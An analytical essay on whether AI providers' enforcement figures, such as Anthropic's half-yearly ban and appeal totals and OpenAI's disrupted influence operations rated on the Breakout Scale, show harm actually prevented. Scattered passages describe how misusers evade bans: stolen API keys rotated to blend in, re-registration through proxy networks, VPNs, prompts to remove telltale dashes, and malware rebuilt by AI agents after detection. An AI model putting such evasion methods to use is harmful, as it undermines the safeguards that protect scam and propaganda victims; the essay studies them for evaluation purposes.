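# Banned accounts and disrupted operations as measures of AI misuse prevented

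## What is counted, and what a count would have to show

Companies that offer AI models over the internet forbid certain uses, including fraud, malware, covert propaganda and the planning of violence. A company that finds a customer breaking its rules can ban the customer by closing their account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish figures on their enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 abusive networks since February 2024. Enforcement counts are published totals of actions like these.

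Outsiders give companies credit for publishing these counts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, described OpenAI's reports as comprehensive and noted that they quantify disruptions. OpenAI deserves that credit for openness, but to show that a ban prevented harm, a count would have to measure the harm that would have occurred without the ban minus the harm that occurred with it. A company knows how many accounts it closed but can't see most of what the banned people did next.

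### How a ban comes about

A ban usually begins when software flags a possible violation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which are versions of Claude set up to recognise particular kinds of violation during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists blocklists, user reports, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Some misuse shows up only across many interactions, such as four hundred requests to translate friendly text messages to strangers, which together look like a scam. To find such cases, Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then examines an account's summaries together.

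Most flags do not end in a ban. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes the typical response as a warning or a blocked reply, with bans reserved for egregious behaviour. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, OpenAI also described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings, and could close the account if the misuse continued. Human reviewers had typically judged the individual violations that led to a closure.

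According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when an exchange is flagged for possible violence, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer investigation, or find an offence that warrants a ban. If the user is banned, OpenAI may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

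When the user is an organisation, linking its accounts to one another is the more laborious part. Investigators look for traces the accounts share. In one case in OpenAI's October 2025 report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money. In another, a cluster of Korean-language accounts was active during the same short periods, and each account was used for a single technical task. OpenAI banned the whole cluster although it could not independently establish who the operators were.

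Banned users may appeal. A Claude user logs in to the closed account and fills out a form, and Anthropic staff look at the case again. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support staff.

Most bans stay between the company and the user, but companies sometimes share their findings. OpenAI passes technical indicators from its investigations to industry partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs a confidential information exchange. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes the scope of this exchange as flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An ordinary romance scammer doesn't obviously fall under any of these. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

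### Mass bans and disrupted operations

These steps produce two sorts of figure, and they measure different things.

Mass bans result from large-scale, largely automated detection, and the public sees only a total. Anthropic's total covers breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on where Claude is available. Anthropic lists sign-up from an unsupported location among its ordinary reasons for a ban, so the total counts a student in the wrong country the same as an extortionist. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives headline totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans. Its European filings do count moderation actions, but OpenAI explains in the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each of which adds to the total, and that it reports warnings under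 the heading for suspensions. It also cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or periods.

A disrupted operation is a set of accounts that investigators attribute to one actor or campaign and ban together. Companies describe these operations one by one in threat reports, which cover misuse they found and acted on. Operations vary widely in size: a malware developer with a handful of accounts counts as one, and so does a scam centre with a staff. Anthropic has described its investigative work as a safety net for harms that its scaled detection misses, so the case studies are not a sample of the mass bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that the company has found. The public therefore knows a good deal about a few dozen operations but almost nothing about the millions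 of other accounts that companies have closed.

### Four questions between a ban and averted harm

The claim that a ban prevented harm depends on what would have happened if the company had not banned the account. Supporting that claim requires answering four questions.

1. Did the company ban the right person?
2. Did that person lose access to the service?
3. Did they lack a substitute?
4. Did the AI matter to the harm they were doing?

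A "no" to any of them brings the harm averted, as far as that person is concerned, down to roughly nothing.

Companies sometimes ban the wrong people. In April 2026 Anthropic shut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and later restored them. The firm's technology chief called it an apparent false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic's notice had stated that staff reviewed the automated signals, so human review did not catch the mistake. Stolen API keys make it even harder to identify who is responsible. Business customers reach Claude with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and a thief's activity shows up under the key owner's name. Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely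 on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Disabling one of those keys interrupts a paying customer's service and still leaves the hacker with the others.

A banned user may also regain access through re-registration, which means returning to the same provider with a new account. OpenAI reported that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often respond to a disruption by trying to start again with some of their habits changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that proxy networks, which resell access to AI models through many accounts they control, replace each banned account with a new one.

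Someone who does lose the service may move to another provider or to a model they run themselves, which is called displacement. Switching can be quick. When Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, the Chinese developer Zhipu released a migration kit for Claude users within hours, with 20 million free tokens (the units in which providers meter text), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The companies cut off were businesses rather than criminals, but the kit would work for anyone. Some misusers don't need to switch because they already use different models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI observed in the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

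Someone whose account is banned can switch to an open-weight model, which no provider can take away because anyone can download its files and run them without the developer's supervision. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can monitor such models centrally and that users can remove their safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their guardrails removed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026.

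Not every banned user has an equivalent model to switch to. Running the largest open-weight models takes money and expertise, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the danger from them as concentrated among well-resourced actors. The best open-weight models also trailed the best closed ones by about a year, according to 2025 data in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such a lag hardly matters for phishing emails, which an older model writes well enough, but it might matter a great deal for finding unknown flaws in security software.

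Marginal contribution is the part of an operation's harm that depends on its having the AI service, and it evidently ranges from almost none of the harm to most of it. In some operations it looks slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers in its October 2025 report gained capabilities they could not have got from public sources, and one scam centre, probably in Myanmar, was using ChatGPT partly to assign desks and dormitory places. But AI can add to harm without providing a new capability. A scammer who can suddenly translate into twelve languages, for example, can reach many more victims. Anthropic tries to measure something close to marginal contribution, which it calls "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It concluded in its September 2026 report that individual operators were sustaining campaigns against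 many victims, work that a year earlier would have required many skilled people.

A correct ban can fail to prevent any loss. Suppose a man advertises flats that do not exist, using a chatbot to write the adverts, and collects deposits of $900. The provider's software flags him, a reviewer confirms the fraud, and the provider closes his account. That evening he switches to a rival's free chatbot, and the adverts go up on schedule. Three people pay him that month, as many as would have paid without the ban, so the loss is $2,700 either way. Now suppose instead that he writes poor English and knows of no other tool, so only one person falls for the adverts he writes himself. The ban then prevents a loss of $1,800, but it adds one to the provider's enforcement count, just as it did in the first case.

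### Three readings of a count

The count can be read as a measure of harm prevented, but that reading depends on favourable answers to four questions, which the count does not provide. The companies present their work in a similar way. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI's disruptions included preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to control populations. There is a reasonable case for this reading. A ban takes a tool away from someone whom the provider has found misusing it, and many casual offenders presumably do not return. Others may never try because they expect the provider to catch them, and a count could even understate the harm prevented because it leaves these people out.

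On a more sceptical reading, a count shows only activity. The total can rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved, the rules have become stricter, or the same people keep coming back. Someone who has lost five accounts adds five to the total, so a provider that is bad at keeping people out may report a larger number than one that is good at it. It would help to estimate prevalence, the share of all use or all accounts that breaks the rules, from a sample. If prevalence fell while bans rose, that would at least suggest that enforcement was making progress. Some security professionals go further and dismiss the threat reports as marketing, an attitude that Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* criticises. The sceptical reading does not require dismissing the reports, since bans may do a lot of good even if the total does not show how much.

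On the remaining view, enforcement is valuable because it hinders misusers and teaches defenders. Misusers need time, new accounts and new habits to start again. Defenders also learn from each investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes turning findings into better classifiers and policies, and OpenAI credits exchanges with Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, with leading to further enforcement against scammers. If this view is right, the size of the count matters little, because defenders may learn more from one well-investigated operation than from a million automatic closures. However, enforcement may hinder misusers only slightly. One scam network disguised its use of AI by asking ChatGPT to leave out the long dashes that readers associated with machine writing. AI can also make evasion easier. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware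 automatically whenever a security product detected it.

The three readings imply different outcomes in the weeks and months after a ban. If bans prevent harm, the actor's harmful activity should drop and stay down. If the count reflects only the provider's enforcement activity, the harm should continue at about its old level through a new account or another model. If bans are useful because they hinder actors and inform other defenders, the actor should return later, on a smaller scale or at greater expense, or other defenders should catch them sooner. A provider can sometimes see an actor return to its own service, but a move to a rival or a downloaded model becomes known only if someone else finds it and publishes the finding.

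## Anthropic's ban totals from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals received and bans reversed for every half-year since July 2024. The figures below come from its transparency page of February 2025 and the updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The two right-hand columns are ratios of Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
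|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's ban total fell by more than a third in early 2025 and roughly doubled in the second half of that year. It then rose almost eightfold, to an average of about 63,000 bans a day.

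### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic reversed about 25 times as many bans in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while bans and appeals each rose only about eightfold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3 or 4% to 10.6%. Anthropic has not said why. Its automated systems may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or more of the people appealing may have had a good case.

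Multiplying 10.6% by 11.4 million gives 1.2 million wrongful bans, but this estimate is valid only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned. Fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal, and the people who appeal are an unusual group. A programmer whose work is locked inside Claude has a strong reason to appeal, while a fraudster with many spare accounts has little, since opening another takes minutes. This difference would make the true error rate lower than 10.6%. But many innocent people don't appeal either, especially if they had a free account and can sign up with a competitor.

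The same ban and appeal figures are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, receives 3,500 appeals and reverses 370 bans, roughly Anthropic's proportions for early 2026. If 500 of the bans were mistakes, the error rate is 0.5%, and about three-quarters of the wrongly banned users appealed successfully. If 10,000 were mistakes, the error rate is 10%, and only about one in 27 did.

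The reversals give a rough minimum of one mistaken ban in 270, assuming that each reversal corrected a mistake rather than giving a rule-breaker a second chance, and that the appeals concern bans from the same six months. It is a minimum because reviewers presumably also refuse some appeals that deserve to succeed. ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, took the refusal of nine appeals in ten as a sign that appealing was close to useless. It also described a paying customer whom Anthropic told that its decision was final, without citing a specific rule. The high refusal rate proves little by itself, since good reviewers would refuse that many appeals if nine in ten appellants had broken the rules. Refusals without a reason are more worrying, because customers can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is.

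Mistaken bans can also come in clusters, like the one NDTV reported at Belo. Anthropic does not state whether it subtracts reversed bans from its totals. A ban also does not require proof, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to terminate access if it suspects a violation.

### Possible reasons for the rise

Anthropic has not publicly explained why bans rose so steeply in 2026. Its other disclosures allow a partial test of the likely reasons.

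Anthropic's growth is the obvious candidate to explain the rise in bans. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the second half of that year. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold and bans grew 16- or 17-fold, which are roughly similar increases. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, however, bans grew nearly eightfold while revenue grew nearly fivefold.

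Revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, though. Customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, so much of the revenue growth came from existing customers. Consumer data suggest a smaller increase. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) cites an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which found that Claude's paid subscribers had more than doubled in early 2026. If the total number of accounts had also doubled, bans per account would still have quadrupled. But card payments don't cover free accounts, which are the easiest to open in bulk.

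It is harder to test whether misuse itself increased, since better detection would also raise the count. Anthropic's child-safety figures illustrate the problem. The company reports images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and the total was 15,079. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only hash-matching as a detection method. By January 2026 it also mentioned classifiers, and in July it attributed 2,018 of the latest reports to a classifier that can recognise uncatalogued images. Hash-matching, which finds only catalogued images, would have missed those, so part of the increase came from better detection.

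There was little more than one of these reports per thousand bans, so most of the eightfold rise must have another source. Better detection may well have contributed to the rest, but the only expansion that Anthropic has dated came after the record half-year, which ended in June. The company said in its IPO prospectus that it expanded its systems for spotting violations and restricting accounts in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

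Bans of replacement accounts could add up quickly. Anthropic once found a proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Fifty networks of that size, each losing ten full sets of accounts, would explain the ten million extra bans. A trade in such accounts does exist. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts.

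Replacement accounts are unlikely to explain all of the increase in bans. People who run throwaway accounts should rarely appeal, so if they had supplied nearly all of the extra bans, appeals per 100 bans should have dropped sharply. The ratio only fell from 3.6 to 3.5. That could also be because some networks automate their appeals, or because throwaway accounts made up the same large share of bans all along. Still, Anthropic received almost 350,000 more appeals than in the previous half-year, and a larger share of them succeeded.

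Anthropic also widened its stated grounds for a ban. In both 2025 editions, it named only breaches of its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also named its consumer and commercial terms of service and its supported-region policy, which sets out where people may use Claude. It had tightened the region rules in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) because firms from restricted countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new wording may describe a new practice or one Anthropic already followed, so the first two totals may not count the same kinds of bans as the last two. The change can't explain the eightfold rise, because Anthropic used the same wording before and after the rise.

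However, a company can enforce an unchanged rule more strictly. Inc. Russia (2026) reported complaints from Russian users in spring 2026, passport checks in some cases from April, and several hundred Russians losing access in May. That is far fewer than ten million, but the same rule also covers other places, including mainland China, Hong Kong and Iran. In a larger wave of closures on 1 October, people in Russia and Hong Kong lost accounts they had used for months through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The total for the second half of 2026 may therefore be higher still.

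Growth combined with stricter enforcement seems to fit the figures best. Growth would raise bans and appeals in proportion, and stricter enforcement would add more bans with arguable grounds for appeal. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the number of bans for each reason.

### What the totals leave out

European law comes closest to requiring such a breakdown. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and its overview refers readers to separate data templates for the figures. The data cover only those features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, that fall under the Act. They also cannot explain the jump, because the record half-year began on 1 January 2026.

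The headline totals don't show severity either, since a hundred would-be makers of biological weapons would be too few to change the rounded figures. Nor does Anthropic publish how many people were behind the accounts, and one person can account for many bans. A woman who sells tickets to nonexistent concerts, for example, might use a chatbot to write to buyers and register again with a new email address each time the provider closes her account. After ten closures, the count has gone up by ten, but there is still one swindler, who has lost a few afternoons and cheated about as many buyers as she would have anyway. If 1,000 people like her each lost one account in the first half of the year and eight in the second, the provider's half-yearly total would rise from 1,000 to 8,000 with no additional swindlers. That is about the rate of increase Anthropic reported for 2026.

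The number of active accounts is also missing. If Claude had 50 million accounts, 11.4 million bans would be about 23% of them, and if it had 500 million, about 2.3%. Public information does little to narrow this range. For the European Union, Anthropic says only that its average monthly users in the six months to October 2025 were "well below" 45 million, the threshold in the Digital Services Act. The research firm Emarketer, cited in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, or something like 16 million people. Compared with figures of that size, 11.4 million bans in six months seem too many to have fallen mainly on established users. Many of the banned accounts were presumably new, like one that ITHome described, which Anthropic closed 15 minutes after registration, before its owner had sent a message. For accounts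 like that, the number of new registrations would be a better denominator than the number of active users.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

Without a ban total from OpenAI, the nearest comparison is child-safety reports. OpenAI made 126,597 of these in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as Anthropic. The gap may reflect little more than ChatGPT's larger user base, since Emarketer's forecast puts its share of US internet users at nearly seven times Claude's. It does not establish that OpenAI polices its users more closely or that they behave worse.

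OpenAI's European filing has a more informative design than Anthropic's headline total of 11.4 million because it sorts moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. Readers can separate fraud from child abuse, for example, which they can't do with Anthropic's total. But the filing covers only users in the EU, and its suspensions column includes warnings, so readers can't use it to count people who lost access. OpenAI also reports how many networks it has disrupted, but the networks vary too much in size to convert that figure into a number of accounts.

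Google publishes even less that could support a comparison. Its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms, such as YouTube, and its search engine, but not its Gemini chatbot. Google's threat-intelligence staff write up misuse of Gemini as case studies, much as OpenAI's investigators do for ChatGPT.

### Prevalence as an alternative

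Social media companies have long faced the same objection to their removal totals, and some now also publish estimates of prevalence. Meta, for example, takes a random sample of views of Facebook posts. Reviewers judge whether each post broke the rules, and Meta uses the results to estimate the share of all views that went to posts that did. For the first quarter of 2025, it estimated that 7 or 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of bullying or harassment, up from 6 or 7 the previous quarter.

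The sample includes posts that Meta's software missed, so the estimate doesn't depend on how much the company catches. After Meta cut back its automated removals in January 2025, a drop in the removal total could have meant either less bullying or less enforcement. The sample suggested that bullying had increased slightly.

An AI company could sample conversations in the same way, but this would work poorly for rare offences. Suppose that one conversation in a million involves serious malware. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no such case, and the company could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. Across a billion conversations, that upper limit would equal 300,000 cases, when there were really 1,000. The company could have a model label a million conversations instead, but if the model wrongly flagged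 one innocent conversation in a thousand, people would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

Choosing a unit to sample is also difficult. A reviewer can usually judge a Facebook post on its own, but some misuse of a chatbot, such as the four hundred translated messages, shows up only across a whole account. Sampling whole accounts would solve that problem, but staff or software would have to read months of private conversations from people nobody suspects of misuse. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no copy of their conversations, so there would be nothing to sample.

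Even a good estimate of prevalence would measure something different from Meta's. The number of people who see a bullying post is a fair guide to the harm it does, but usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, and any harm comes later, when the user sends the phishing email or runs the malware. Prevalence would show how much forbidden use gets past a provider's defences, which a ban total cannot, but not how many people that use hurt. It would probably work best for common offences such as spam and romance scams.

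Anthropic has published one figure that resembles prevalence, in its prospectus. It estimated that customers whose use broke its rules had brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or ended their access. Vedomosti put this at between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. Unlike the ban total, the figure has a denominator. But it covers only customers Anthropic had identified, and the company warned that the estimate could change as its monitoring uncovered more, so it still depends on detection in a way that a random sample would not. Because it measures revenue, it also gives more weight to customers who paid more, such as large resellers, and excludes anyone who misused a free account, such as a stalker.

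### The count as a target

A ban total becomes less informative once a company is rewarded for raising it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistic tends to stop tracking what it used to track when people are under pressure to improve it.

A provider could easily raise its ban total. It could close accounts for offences that used to earn a warning, or act on weaker suspicions and leave the appeals process to correct the mistakes. It could also check new users later. Suppose software tries to open 10,000 accounts in one night from the same few computers. A provider that recognises the pattern during registration refuses them all and has no bans to report. If it runs the same check the next morning instead, it reports 10,000 bans, but it has done slightly worse because the people behind the software had a few hours of access.

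There is no evidence that Anthropic inflates its totals, and it has a financial reason to ban fewer paying customers. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and slow its growth, and that some banned users may return through replacement accounts. The financial reason does not apply to free accounts, which cost a company little to close. Anthropic could also face outside pressure to raise its totals, for example if a regulator or rating organisation scored providers by how many accounts they banned.

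## OpenAI's disrupted influence operations, rated by reach

OpenAI has no ban total to compare with Anthropic's, but for one kind of misuse, influence operations, it reports an outcome as well as a count. These operations are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. After OpenAI bans the accounts involved, its investigators look for the operators' posts and articles online and assess how far they spread. They usually then rate the operation on a six-level scale.

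OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, but these were of every kind, so the count alone is a poor measure of influence operations. OpenAI disrupted ten operations in the three months before its June 2025 report, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). They included a spam campaign by a marketing company in the Philippines and a recruitment scam linked to Cambodia, as well as propaganda from China, Russia and Iran. The total also seems out of date, because Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* still gave it as more than 40 in August 2026, after OpenAI had published several more cases.

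### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later became principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, proposed the Breakout Scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. "Breakout" means that people outside both the operation and the community where it first posted start sharing its content.

| Category | How far the content has spread | OpenAI's example |
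|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | "Nine-emdash Line" |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout to real audiences | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the news media | "Bogus Bylines" (its articles) |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities repeat it or respond to it | "Dark Clark" |
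| 6 | A change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

The categories rank operations by the kinds of places their content reaches, not by how many people see it. An operation can stay in Category 2 even if its video gets a million views on a single platform, and another may reach Category 4 through an article in a newspaper with 500 readers. The steps between categories are also unequal, so adding or averaging the ratings does not give a measure of harm.

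OpenAI's first ratings, in May 2024, were low. None of the five influence operations it described scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

### Operations with little or no audience

The operators of "Tech and Tariffs", probably based in China, used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons attacking US tariffs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put the campaign in Category 1 because it ran on one platform and most posts drew little or no response. At about the same time, OpenAI banned a second Chinese group, "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the group's own activity but did not rate the campaign separately. "Data Center Bandwagon" posted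 on several platforms, so by the scale's definitions it would fit Category 2 better than Category 1.

Both groups probably had access to a replacement for ChatGPT. OpenAI noted the irony of Chinese operators using American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not tell why they had done so. It had earlier reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models.

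"Nine-emdash Line", also from China, was busier but hardly more successful. On X, Instagram and TikTok, its operators posted about Vietnam's environmental record in the South China Sea, accused the Philippine president of drug use, and insulted Hong Kong democracy activists. One operator criticised the activists from one account and then praised them from another. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) rates the operation Category 2 because most posts got little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from other accounts in the network.

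The Philippine news site Philstar independently discovered part of the network on X, where it had kept operating after OpenAI banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts. The operators had lost a writing tool but still had their X accounts, which X had to suspend separately.

The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. Its website carried a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia, along with scholarly articles under the names of well-known academics. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere. The institute also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts as affiliates, but none of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

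ChatGPT had a small part in the campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), operators in Russia used it mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, while the articles and the index came from elsewhere. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts are fairly weak evidence of an audience, since anyone can buy followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. The institute's website was still online after the bans, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

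### Operations that reached the news media

OpenAI gave its two highest ratings in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators of "Bogus Bylines", who appeared to be in Iran, invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

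The articles were rated 4 for reach. The same operators had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports a rating of 2 for the comments. The separate ratings show that the articles worked and the comments didn't, while a count of disrupted operations includes both as a single operation.

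OpenAI did not name the outlets, but journalists identified some. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors at the Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Monitor responded that it was reviewing how it handles submissions. Another outlet was the American site Daily Kos, where one persona had posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff do not review before publication. Category 4 is meant to capture successes such as getting past an editor. Posting in an open community section is closer to writing on social media, so a count of 100 articles somewhat overstates the achievement. The 2 million Facebook followers are likewise an upper limit on the possible audience, and nobody has reported how many of them read an article.

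"Dark Clark" was a Russian operation aimed mostly at turning Latin Americans against Ukraine. Its operators ran a sham research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated it 5, the first such rating it had given, because politicians in several countries had responded publicly to the operation's material.

The best-documented example began in Peru. According to an internal report that the operators wrote with ChatGPT, they impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people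 who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

In a second example, a forged recording circulated during the Bolivian protests of May 2026. In it, an employee of the state water company seemed to reveal that the government would declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied this, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed NBC News's reporting.

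Anyone can look up the school event and the politician's remark, but it is harder to establish that the operators caused the event. That claim seems to rest largely on what they told their superiors, and they had reason to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes how they asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI said it could not corroborate all of their claims. It has firmer evidence for some of the forgeries, because the operators wrote fake documents and audio scripts in ChatGPT and some of the results later appeared online.

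The Iranian operators also inflated their results in internal reports, using what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation" of how much attention their comments had received. Investigators need other evidence of an operation's impact, but they can reasonably use such documents to learn its methods. For example, the Chinese operation "Sneer Review", which OpenAI reported in June 2025, used ChatGPT to write its own performance review, and OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

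A rating also covers the whole operation, including the parts that never involved ChatGPT. The "Dark Clark" operators used the chatbot mainly to write reports to their superiors, and the local employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves, so losing ChatGPT probably did little more than slow their paperwork. The ban may have hurt the Iranians more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. If so, AI added more to the operation with the lower rating.

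Operators can expose themselves by using a chatbot, even if they use it only for paperwork. Linvill thought the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped get them caught. OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities and published much of them, which gave the local researchers a chance to learn who had been employing them. That benefit came from the investigation and would have been much the same if OpenAI had published its findings but left the accounts open.

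### "Stop News" and the second ban

OpenAI has described one operator, "Stop News", in enough detail to compare its activity before and after a ban. This Russian operation, apparently the work of a marketing company, ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Its French-language material praised Russia's role in Africa and attacked France and the United States, and its English-language material criticised Ukraine. The company also wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, which suggests that propaganda was one of several lines of business. OpenAI first reported banning the operation's accounts in *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024).

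The operators came back, and in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI described banning more accounts that had been producing content for the same sham news sites.

The returning operators rarely used ChatGPT to make images, although the original operation had made an unusually large number with it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, also found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their findings. This is rare evidence from outside OpenAI that an operation changed its methods after enforcement.

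But the operators had turned to video. They pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, asked for a video script, had the script translated into French, and requested a description and hashtags for the video. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for each, apparently to feed into another company's video generator. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader who had appeared on TikTok by January 2025, about three months after OpenAI's first report. OpenAI's models do not appear to have made the newsreader, and the company could not establish which service did. The operators had therefore re-registered with OpenAI for text while using other providers for video, so a ban by any one company would have removed only some of their tools.

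The audience remained small. By August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 per video, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or cited them in the media.

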